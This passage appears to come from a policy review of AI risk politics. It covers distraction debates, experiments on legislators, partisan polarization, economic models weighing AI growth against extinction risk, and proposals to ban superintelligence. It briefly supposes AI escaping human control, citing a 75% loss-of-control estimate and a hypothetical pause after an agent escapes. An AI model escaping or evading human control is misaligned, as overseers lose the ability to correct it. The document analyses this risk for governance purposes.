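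Participants in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. They thought the two would matter about equally if they happened.

The experiments can't show what happens to a government's agenda. Survey respondents can rate two dangers as equally serious, but a committee with limited time may have to choose which one gets a hearing. Participants also saw only a handful of headlines once, whereas a minister may hear the same warning from advisers and chief executives for years. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in saying that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes more carefully that the experiments count against a simple version of the claim about individuals but leave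 open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Grants, searches and laws

*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, used evidence from 2023 to look beyond surveys for signs that concern about extinction distracts from present harms. Its author works in AI governance and discloses being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. President Biden's executive order, issued months after the *Statement on AI Risk*, still dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Google searches for existential risk had no clear effect on searches for most people who criticize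 AI's present harms, although searches for copyright seemed to fall a little.

The essay also cites evidence for the other side, noting that three of the four discussions about risk at the Bletchley summit concerned subjects related to existential risk. The author rightly calls each strand of evidence weak. A foundation that quadrupled its grants might have given even more if nobody had mentioned extinction, and grants can take months to reflect a change of mood.

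Governments did later give less attention to present harms. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute said it would not focus on bias, and the White House wanted references to misinformation and diversity removed from federal guidance. But by then those governments were talking much less about extinction than about security and growth. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation on American policy before the warnings of 2023, describes an earlier version of this pattern, in which policymakers paid more attention to AI ethics than before, but partly in a superficial way, and absorbed it into their concern with innovation and geopolitical competition. *Looking through a policy window* similarly concludes that advocates of AI ethics had only partial success, because policymakers added their ideas to a traditional innovation strategy. If something is drawing attention away from present harms, economic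 rivalry is a more likely cause than fear of extinction.

### Emails to legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports one of the few experiments on lawmakers. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story about AI, others contained expert information, and those sent to a comparison group contained only background on the think tank. Stories increased engagement by 34% over the comparison group, and expert information by 28%.

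These percentages are relative, so if 100 offices in 1,000 would have responded to the plain email, 134 would respond to a story and 128 to expert information. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, treat the two as equally persuasive and suggest that stories help legislators learn about the subject quickly. Legislators in states with less experience of AI were more receptive to both.

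The researchers also varied whether an email emphasised the ethics of AI or its economic effects, and legislators responded equally to each, which suggests that framing does not decide everything. Offices that received something substantial were more likely to engage, whether it was about ethics or economics. But the experiment predated ChatGPT and did not test a warning of extinction. Responding to an email is also very different from voting for a bill.

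*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) describes economic, geopolitical and ethical frames that compete for US policymakers' attention. Schiff found that the public influenced policymakers only when it discussed the economic side of AI. A campaign could therefore persuade millions of people that a system is unjust without changing legislators' positions, at least until someone connects the injustice with jobs or prices.

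### Options that nobody proposes

A framing can also keep an option out of the debate. Before the Gulf War, for example, American elites argued over sanctions and invasion but hardly mentioned negotiation. *The Policy Umwelt* (2026), an article in The International Journal of Press/Politics, takes its title from the word for the world as a particular animal perceives it. It argues that AI narratives "actively constrain the horizon of conceivable governance options", a strong claim because it concerns which options people can conceive of, not just which ones they favor.

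Published documents alone can't establish that officials could not conceive of a policy option, because officials who never thought of it and officials who rejected it in private may publish the same text. A researcher can use these documents to show that certain narratives and certain remedies tend to appear together, and perhaps that the range of remedies narrowed after a narrative spread. To find out whether people could conceive of an option, she would need interviews, early drafts or an experiment. She might give people different accounts of AI and ask them to list every policy they can think of before showing them any.

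"Unthinkable" also seems too strong for the public debate of 2026. City councils have stopped data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for a pause in AI development. The thesis is more plausible for diplomatic texts such as the Bletchley Declaration, which leaves out standing limits, but the signatories may have considered such limits and known they would never agree on them.

### What experts disagree about

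Framing matters less if people disagree mainly about facts that research can settle. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to split arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, in episodes from 2018 to March 2026, into claims about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. It then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a difference that would remain even if the pair resolved all their others.

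In arguments about existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. Causes and forecasts were both well above their share of the claims in the arguments themselves. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks the danger is exaggerated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent system. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether dangerous abilities will arrive gradually and whether people could recover from a failure. Forecasts mattered even more in arguments about jobs. Values and definitions played a larger part in arguments about AI companions, where people disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, though that sample was too small for firm conclusions.

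By the definitions used here, the podcast dispute over extinction is largely technical, because the guests share a goal and disagree about how the world works. This is a problem for critics who think the dispute merely disguises a conflict of interests. But the guests were mostly arguing about whether the danger exists. Two people who both put the chance of disaster at 2% can still disagree about whether a private company should be allowed to take that risk, and a count of disagreements about forecasts would miss this. The guests are also a narrow group, and language models did most of the sorting. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that check supports only the extraction, not how the models classified the disagreements.

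Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, also think that researchers who study present harms and those who study catastrophe differ mainly in how likely they consider an uncontrollable AI. They add that the two groups have different values. The first gives priority to people who are already badly off, while the second tends to count everyone equally, including future generations. Yet both groups distrust AI companies and support many of the same laws, and Bristow and colleagues worry that people who sort themselves into two hostile camps will stop noticing this.

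### From bipartisan to partisan

Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about forecasts could become conflicts of identity, which evidence can no longer resolve. Research on American state politics lends that warning some support. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators around the end of 2021 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Republicans and Democrats cooperated at first, partly because neither party had settled on what kind of problem AI was, and both listened to academics who seemed neutral.

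Advocates used this uncertainty. AI affects policing, insurance, education and many other fields, so they could attach a bill to whichever field was politically easiest, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". Legislators who might have fought over AI as a racial justice issue could agree on it as an insurance pricing issue. This became harder as the parties connected AI with subjects they already fought about, lobbyists organised, and legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones.

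Only about 2% of the legislators invited took the survey. The case studies cover laws that passed, and bills that divide the parties often fail, so early cooperation probably looks more common than it was. The account still explains why the same concern can unite legislators in one debate and divide them in another. It also suggests that an issue can be intensely political without being partisan. Opposition to data centres, for example, is local and fierce, and it comes from supporters of both parties.

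### Quiet compromise or a broad coalition

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether to welcome any of this. In 2026 they argued mainly about whether to build a popular movement with people who care about jobs, children or electricity bills.

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues against raising the political profile of AI. He thinks that once the public cares strongly about an issue, policy follows the general mood. He expects voters to blame AI for any rise in unemployment, whatever the cause, and politicians to fit AI into arguments they already make. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has long campaigned against unaccountable corporations. Leicht considers a bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez an ineffective version of a bad idea, and a warning of what popular pressure produces. He accepts that redistribution needs such pressure, but he thinks rules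 for frontier models are easy to get wrong and that a badly designed rule can do more harm than none, for instance by encouraging companies to use their best models only internally.

Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left for the advocacy group Humans First, calls this outlook a kind of "anti-politics" in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Congress will act on AI sooner or later, he says, and the people who have organised will shape the result. In his view, protests about jobs, surveillance and data centres all stem from the same problem, which is that a few investors and executives have too much power and nobody to restrain them.

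Polls support McCoy's view of how to attract people. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Headlines about extinction can make people somewhat more worried without getting them to protest, and a march against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and report that concern rises when the subject is work, relationships or mental health. They think people avoid the thought of their own death and find no place for themselves in a story where everyone dies. Several of them work for campaigning organisations,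 so they have a professional interest in the result, but their finding agrees with what Hoes and Gilardi's participants said.

AI's unpopularity is a poor guide to policy, however. A voter who dislikes AI may want compensation for artists, a ban on chatbots for children or a quieter neighbourhood. Leicht points out that a varied alliance defeated attempts to stop states from regulating AI because its members only had to oppose the same thing, but that its divisions showed when it had to propose something. He also fears that experts will lose their credibility, which he counts among the movement's main assets. The state debates support his concern, because academics helped both parties agree while neither party saw them as opponents. If a researcher campaigns with one party's candidates, the other party may stop reading her test results.

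Leicht recognises the democratic objection to his view. He replies that elected representatives may try to solve the problem quietly first, and that voters can judge the outcome at the next presidential election. That would be a good answer if politicians alone decided how much the public heard. But he also suggests that both industry and its critics could use political spending to persuade politicians to talk about something else. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million. If donors pay for a compromise and also pay to keep it out of the campaign, voters will have little chance to judge it.

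His argument is strongest on technical details. Few voters have a useful opinion on how to test whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent, and a public dispute would probably not improve the test. His argument is much weaker on the political questions of how much danger the public should accept and who may impose it.

People who join a coalition because of one symptom of a problem may leave once someone fixes that symptom, a weakness the coalition's supporters tend to overlook. Data centre operators have begun generating their own electricity on site, so far mostly from gas, which has brought new protests about pollution. If an operator found a clean source and paid its full cost, many neighbours would have little left to object to, and the company could still train the same model.

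## The claim that safety and economic growth support each other

Governments often promise that AI will be both safe and good for the economy. This promise can reassure voters who fear the technology without alarming investors who want to sell it. Some officials also claim that each goal helps the other, because safety makes growth possible and growth pays for safety. If they are right, nobody has to decide how much growth to give up for safety, and the political problem of choosing between them becomes a technical problem of finding the right safeguards.

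### What British officials have claimed

In a speech at the Royal Society a week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak argued that AI safety and economic growth support each other. According to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, he said that by becoming a "global leader in safe AI", Britain would "attract even more of the new jobs and investment". In a transcript, *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, he calls sharing the new safety institute's work both morally right and "the right thing economically", because "the future of AI is safe AI". The UK Government's announcement of the speech, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, presents dealing with the risks as a way to "seize the enormous opportunities", including higher productivity.

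The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes AI as central to Britain's plan for growth and says that the technology's security risks "must be addressed to build public trust and ensure safe adoption". The introduction assumes this link between security and growth without arguing for it.

Sunak's argument is about where investors put their money. If a laboratory opens in London instead of Paris, Britain gains investment that France loses, and if every country were equally good at safe AI, none would have an advantage. The institute's argument could hold in every country at once, since people anywhere might use AI more if they trusted it. In this respect it resembles ecological modernisation, the view that strict environmental standards can benefit industry too.

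In the same speech, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate and would always presume in favour of innovation. "Safe AI" therefore meant a public institute that tests models, which costs investors very little. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that Labour has since delayed its promised law for fear of losing investment. If so, Labour can't believe that every worthwhile safety measure attracts investment.

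### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the claim, that some safety measures raise growth, is almost certainly true. A bank won't give a chatbot access to its customers' accounts until the developer shows that the chatbot doesn't leak their data, so a safeguard against leaks can make a sale possible. One such case establishes the weak form, but it doesn't show that other safeguards will also pay for themselves.

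In its strong form, the claim is that no warranted safety measure lowers growth. A measure is warranted if its benefits, including the harm it prevents, justify its costs. One counterexample would refute this claim, and the response to Covid-19 is probably one. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Even if everyone who would have died had been an average worker, their deaths would have cut output by only about 0.3%. Some of the 4% loss would have happened without restrictions, because frightened people stayed at home. But anyone who thinks the restrictions were worth a substantial part of that loss accepts that protecting lives can be right even when it shrinks the economy.

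A defender of the strong form can reply that disasters also destroy output, so we should compare expected growth. Suppose a safeguard costs 0.5% of output and reduces the risk of total collapse from 2% to 1%. Expected output is then 98% of its disaster-free level without the safeguard and about 98.5% (0.99 × 0.995) with it. The safeguard raises expected growth, although a country that would have escaped the disaster anyway ends up 0.5% poorer.

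If the safeguard costs 2% instead, expected output falls to about 97%. People may still want it, because a collapse would kill them as well as impoverish them. The strong form can therefore fail even on this more generous reading. A defender could also call any measure that lowers growth unwarranted, but that would make the claim true by definition, and the defender would be assuming that growth matters more than anything the measure protects.

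### From safety to trust, and from trust to use

The institute's argument holds only if safety increases trust, people who trust AI use it more, and their use makes the economy grow.

People can't inspect a model themselves, so it is reasonable for them to rely on someone who has tested it, as they do with medicines. But the public doesn't see the disasters that engineers prevent, and may never reward that work. European regulators have repeatedly judged particular genetically modified crops to be as safe as ordinary ones, yet many Europeans still distrust these crops and few farmers there grow them. Safety work can even reduce trust. A developer that admits it can't rule out a dangerous hacking ability in its model is behaving responsibly, but it also gives people a reason to worry.

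Trust can also grow without safety, through advertising or habit. A patient who believes everything a chatbot tells her about her medicine trusts it too much, but a government that measures success by adoption might be content with that. The discussion paper for Bletchley warned of a loss of both "trust in and trustworthiness of" AI, Computer Weekly reports.

Nuclear power is the best evidence that distrust can stop people from using a technology. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government decided to close all its nuclear plants, and the last ones shut in 2023. An AI catastrophe could have a similar effect, even in countries it did not directly harm. So far, though, AI has spread despite being unpopular with American voters, and hundreds of millions of people around the world use chatbots.

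The people who have to trust AI often don't decide whether to use it. An employer can buy software to screen applicants even if every applicant dislikes it. In 2023 Andrew Pakes of the British trade union Prospect complained that the government had left workers out of the AI Safety Summit while employers were bringing AI into more and more workplaces. Ministers who want businesses to adopt AI may need only employers' trust.

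### From use to growth

AI could greatly raise growth if machines learn to produce new ideas, because the number of human researchers would no longer limit progress. But growth may fall before it rises. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who suggest that companies will first have to reorganise themselves, as factories did when they adopted electricity.

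If most of the growth comes from faster research, public trust matters less than the institute's argument implies. A drug company could spend years using AI to discover medicines without needing the trust of anyone outside the company and its regulator. Trust matters more in hospitals, schools and banks, where millions of people use AI systems or depend on someone who does.

Even if each link between safety and growth is real, their combined effect may be small. Suppose a safety rule makes people trust AI enough to use it 2% more, and this raises output by 0.1%. If the rule costs 0.2% of output, the gain from trust covers only half the cost. The rule may still be worth having because of the harm it prevents, but then its supporters should defend it on that ground.

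### What delay costs

Developers sometimes accept costs for safety. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after the breach of Hugging Face. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model after internal safety tests. A company that delays a product gives up sales and may lose customers to a rival.

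These delays are evidence against the idea that safety is always good for business in the short run. But they are compatible with the weak form of the claim, because releasing an unreliable model could have cost the company more in lawsuits and lost customers. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is clearer evidence of a conflict, since the company did not want to stop while its rivals continued.

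The only estimates of the cost of a longer delay come from models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyzes a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research to make its AI more capable. The scenario starts with the first AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. It uses estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this transition would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of people irreversibly losing control of AI.

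A regulator in the model promises that the monthly risk will stay below about 1% and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. The laboratory starts by putting all its computing power into safety research, and then follows its original schedule. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so if it waits a year, research that would have taken half of its power at the start takes only an eighth, which leaves much more for safety.

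In one version of this plan, the risk falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the regulator to keep both promises. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, the plan with the smallest loss reduces the five-year value by 4.1%.

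Gan reports the risk of losing control and the loss from delay separately, but a rough calculation can combine them. If losing control would wipe out all the benefits to customers, they could expect 25% of the possible value at full speed and about 80% (92% × 87%) under the slower plan. The delay is then well worth it, even though a minister who faces an election within two years would see only the loss.

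The conclusion depends heavily on the 75% figure. If the risk at full speed were 5%, customers could expect 95% of the value without any delay. Even a plan that removed all the risk would reduce this to 87% if it still sacrificed 13% of the value. People might want the plan anyway to save lives, but it would lower expected growth. Gan's results therefore support the strong form only for someone who counts disasters as lost growth and believes they are likely.

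### Jones's model of when to stop

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones uses a simple model to work out how much growth a society should give up if its only way to make AI safer is to stop using it.

People use a powerful AI for T years. Each year it makes their consumption grow at a rate g and carries a risk δ of killing everyone. If consumption starts at c₀, survivors end up with c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume c forever. Let u(c) be their utility, or well-being, with death counting as zero. They should choose T to maximise

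e^(−δT) × u(c).

One more year of AI costs δ × u(c), since it adds a risk δ of losing everything. It also raises consumption by g × c, and each unit of this is worth u′(c), the utility of a little extra consumption. People should stop when the cost equals the gain, which happens when

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value the life of a typical 40-year-old, who might live another 40 years, at about $10 million. That is $250,000 for each remaining year, or roughly six times average annual consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them.

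If g is 10%, five times the long-run American average, and δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10, so people should stop using the AI when a year of life becomes worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

If relative risk aversion is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With c₀ set to 1, u(c) = 6 + ln c, and a year of life is worth 6 + ln c years of consumption. That value reaches 10 when ln c is 4, after consumption has grown about 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%.

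If relative risk aversion is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the one before. Utility is then u(c) = 7 − 1/c, and a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption. This reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. People should stop after about 4.5 years, with a 96% chance of survival. The table gives the results in Jones's paper, with risk converted into chances of survival.

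| Relative risk aversion | Years of AI use if δ = 1% | Final consumption | Chance of survival | Years of AI use if δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 67% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 96% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 98% | 0 |

Two people who agree that the AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction could therefore disagree about how long to use it. One would use it for 40 years, because they think enormous wealth is worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. The other would use it for less than five, because they put well-being at 6 already and think it can never exceed 7, however rich people become, so wealth alone can't justify much risk. Economists can study how individuals trade money against danger, but whether a government may apply those preferences when everybody's lives are at risk is a value judgement.

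The result also depends on the size of the risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should stop at once whatever their risk aversion. The same is true for any risk above about 1.7%. Jones calls the figures of 1% and 2% "completely made up", so a government can't use his model to find out whether the actual risk is above 1.7%.

Rich and poor people would also choose to use the AI for different lengths of time. With a relative risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of her own consumption. At a yearly risk of 1%, she would want to use the AI for more than 11 years. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of her own consumption, and at the same risk she would not want to use the AI at all.

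Benefits of AI besides money can also change the answer. In a second model by Jones, people take a single risk when they adopt the technology. With a relative risk aversion of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% to raise growth from 2% to 10%. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, they should accept up to 29%. Longer lives lose value more slowly than extra consumption does, and they can be compared directly with the lives at risk.

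Jones's planner regards a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, because extinction also prevents future generations from existing, so they would want to stop sooner.

The model neither supports nor refutes the strong form, because it assumes a conflict between safety and growth. Its only safety measure is stopping AI, which ends the growth. It can't test the weak form either, because Jones leaves out safeguards that might make AI more useful. He acknowledges that delaying AI until safety research has lowered the risk may be best. Tom Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, added a decision about pausing to the model. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that some pause is best in certain cases.

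### Whether growth pays for safety

The other half of the claim is that growth helps safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give the most developed argument for this in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They first point out that standing still is dangerous if risky technologies already exist. At a constant yearly risk of 0.1%, for example, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. Faster progress could shorten the dangerous period, provided a safer one follows.

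Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect a safer period because richer societies are willing to buy more safety. A family that can barely afford food won't pay much to avoid a small risk, whereas a rich one gives up only a few luxuries and has a more comfortable life to protect. In their model, the yearly risk is proportional to

A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep after making sacrifices for safety. In their main example α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people make no sacrifices, the risk doubles. But if they go on consuming the same amount as before and devote the rest to safety, x falls by half, and the risk is multiplied by 2 × (½)², which is one half.

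A society that balances consumption and safety optimally lets existential risk rise while it is poor and reduces it once it is rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar theory about pollution. In their example, the yearly risk today is 0.1%, and the chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe is about 65%. A ten-year leap in technology would skip ten years of risk and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

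This is evidence that growth can help safety, but the same example contradicts the strong form of the claim. As the society gets richer, it eventually lets consumption grow by only 0.8% a year, although technology would allow 2%. People give up the other 1.2 percentage points for safety, and in the model this sacrifice is warranted. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their result is not an argument against regulation, because growth reduces risk mainly by making severe regulation come sooner.

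The result also depends on how much people value extra wealth. If relative risk aversion is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain in the long run, because people keep choosing consumption and the risk falls too slowly or not at all. Log utility, which has a relative risk aversion of 1, therefore leads to eventual disaster in this model, whereas in Jones's model it leads to a large gamble.

The most important assumption for AI is that policy is good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology speeds up but safety measures improve only with the passage of time, and the acceleration reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. Legislatures and safety institutes may be in that position, since faster AI progress doesn't automatically help a parliament pass laws more quickly.

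They also assume in their main model that the danger comes from having a technology. If it comes from developing one, moving faster can itself increase the danger. Suppose a company develops the same series of models twice as fast. If the risk per month stays the same, the total risk halves because the work takes half as long. If the risk per month doubles, the total is unchanged, and if it quadruples, the total doubles. Hurried testing could plausibly quadruple the monthly risk, but nobody knows how the risk of developing AI changes with speed.

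The argument is about all technologies advancing together. Faster progress in engineering viruses may leave people safer overall if vaccines also advance faster, but it would not do so alone. A government that subsidises frontier AI is accelerating one technology, so it needs separate evidence that safety research will keep up.

The United States has become rich enough to pay for much more AI safety than it does, and its actual spending suggests that policy is far from ideal. Jones finds that in most of his scenarios the country could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even without counting the welfare of future generations. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that comes to about 5% of GDP annually, though whether to spend so much depends on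 how effectively the money reduces the risk. Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that a higher risk of extinction makes societies more impatient, because people have less reason to invest in a future that may never come. The chance that anyone will be alive in 50 years to enjoy a benefit is about 61% if the yearly risk is 1%, but only about 22% if it is 3%. A society in greater danger may therefore do less to reduce that danger, unless its institutions give the future extra weight.

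Competition can also keep richer countries from spending more on safety. In a 2019 forum discussion of the first draft of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of falling behind or being conquered can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. The wealth effect describes what a single society would choose for itself, but two rich rivals might both want more safety and still spend their extra income on racing each other.

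Aschenbrenner put the case more boldly in a popular article, *The Risks of Stagnation*, writing that "it is growth that leads to safety". In his more guarded first draft, he warned that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research soon yields less and less.

In a newer version of the joint paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is usually positive and may be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to trade wealth against safety. A minister who wants to defend the present pace of AI with this result would first need to show that the pace is below that rate.

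## Whether that claim rules out structural limits on AI development

A minister who believes that safety and economic growth support each other can easily agree to pay for tests, which cost little and may reassure customers. But if her belief rules out supporting a law that would shrink or slow AI development, she has taken a side in a political dispute, perhaps without noticing. Whether it does rule out such a law became a practical question in September 2026, when members of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in most fields.

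### Which limits are structural

A conditional limit, like the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped, lifts once safeguards are in place. Amodei proposed something similar in June 2026, when he asked for compulsory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A structural limit is a standing restriction on the scale, speed, purpose or ownership of AI development, and a developer can't escape it by showing that one model is safe.

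| Measure | Usual type | When it would be the other type |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power | Structural | If developers may exceed the cap after passing tests |
| Licence | Conditional | If the government fixes how many licences exist or who may hold one |
| Ban on superintelligence | Structural | If a developer could end the ban by passing a test |
| Treaty | Either, depending on its terms | |
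| Data-centre moratorium | Structural | If an accident triggers it and repairs end it |
| Limit on ownership | Structural | If a regulator breaks up only companies that fail safety checks |

The same threshold can be used in either type of rule. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations only triggers duties such as testing. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes an American bill that would require developers to stop work on systems above the same threshold.

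Bans on particular uses are harder to classify. The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery is permanent, but a developer can comply by adding a filter to a model it would have built anyway. A ban on designing AI to launch nuclear weapons would rule out a whole purpose of development, so it would be a structural limit.

Temporary pauses are hard to classify too, because a pause can begin for one kind of reason and end for another. If a company stops training after an agent escapes and restarts after repairs, the pause is conditional. The American bill would halt all covered development at once, regardless of test results, and lift the halt once a new department had written safety rules. That pause would begin as a structural limit but end much like a conditional one.

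### The exclusion argument

The argument that the safety-growth claim leaves no room for structural limits has four steps:

1. Safety is a condition of economic growth.
2. So governments should adopt only safety measures that do not reduce growth.
3. Structural limits reduce the growth of AI development.
4. So governments should not adopt structural limits.

British officials have said something close to the first step, and it may well be true in banks and hospitals. But the second step doesn't follow. If growth depends on safety, a government has a reason to accept expensive safety measures, just as a restaurant that needs a fire certificate to open will pay for sprinklers and give up two tables to make room for another exit.

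The second step follows from the strong form of the claim, that no warranted safety measure lowers growth, but not from the weak form. The strong form is probably false, as the response to Covid-19 suggests, so the second step has little support. A minister may care more about growth than about anything a limit would protect, but that is her own value judgement and doesn't follow from the claim.

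The third step moves from the economy to AI development. Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year and AI contributes one percentage point of that, with 0.7 points coming from businesses learning to use existing models and 0.3 from new frontier models. A cap that halved the contribution of new models would lower annual growth by 0.15 points.

The cap might also prevent losses. If a disaster would permanently destroy a fifth of output, and the cap cut the yearly chance of it by one percentage point, the cap would save an average of 0.2% of output a year, which is more than it cost. But if new models contributed 0.5 points, the cap would cost 0.25 points and the economy would lose more than it saved. Nobody knows the real figures. The cost would be far higher if AI raised growth from 2% to 10%, as in one of Jones's scenarios, though in his models stopping is sometimes the best choice even then.

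Some structural limits might not slow AI down. If a government split a large developer in two, competition could speed both halves up. A county that refuses a data centre may only send it to the next county. The third step gives no grounds for rejecting these measures, though they could fail for other reasons.

So the claim logically rules out structural limits only if someone accepts its strong form and also assumes that any limit that slows AI development slows the economy, even after counting the losses the limit prevents.

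### Options that drop out without an argument

An official looking for measures that serve both safety and growth will quickly find tests, audits and standards, and may never consider a cap on computing power. The cap is then left out of the document even though nobody argued against it. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention standing limits, but this is weak evidence that they were overlooked, since the signatories may have expected no agreement on them.

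By late 2026 it was also harder to accuse leading developers of ignoring structural limits on AI development. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable, instead of asking only how to build it safely. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman cited their belief in human empowerment as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

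A widely discussed option can still have no chance in practice. The Standard reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before developers release new models. The order rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation, so growth seems to have been part of the reason.

Competition is often a better explanation for a company's refusal to slow down than the claim that safety is good for growth. In June 2026 Anthropic's in-house institute offered to help build the systems that a credible slowdown would need. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it added that without a coordinated global slowdown, many actors would keep developing the technology at breakneck speed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and doubted that Anthropic really wanted one. Neither position depends on whether safety is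 good for growth. A company could think that a slowdown would make everyone richer in the long run and still refuse to slow down alone.

### Proposals to prohibit or slow development

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. Unlike the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, it names a particular measure, which is a structural limit because no company could lift the prohibition by showing that its own model was safe. Scientific agreement is mostly a technical matter and public support is a political one, but the statement doesn't say who would decide whether either condition had been met.

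The following month MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power anyone may use for training, prohibit some kinds of research, and check compliance by tracking AI chips. People could keep using existing AI, which would preserve much of its economic benefit. The researchers acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

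National legislators have moved sooner. By early September 2026, Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported bills in both the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the best-known bill later that month. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison.

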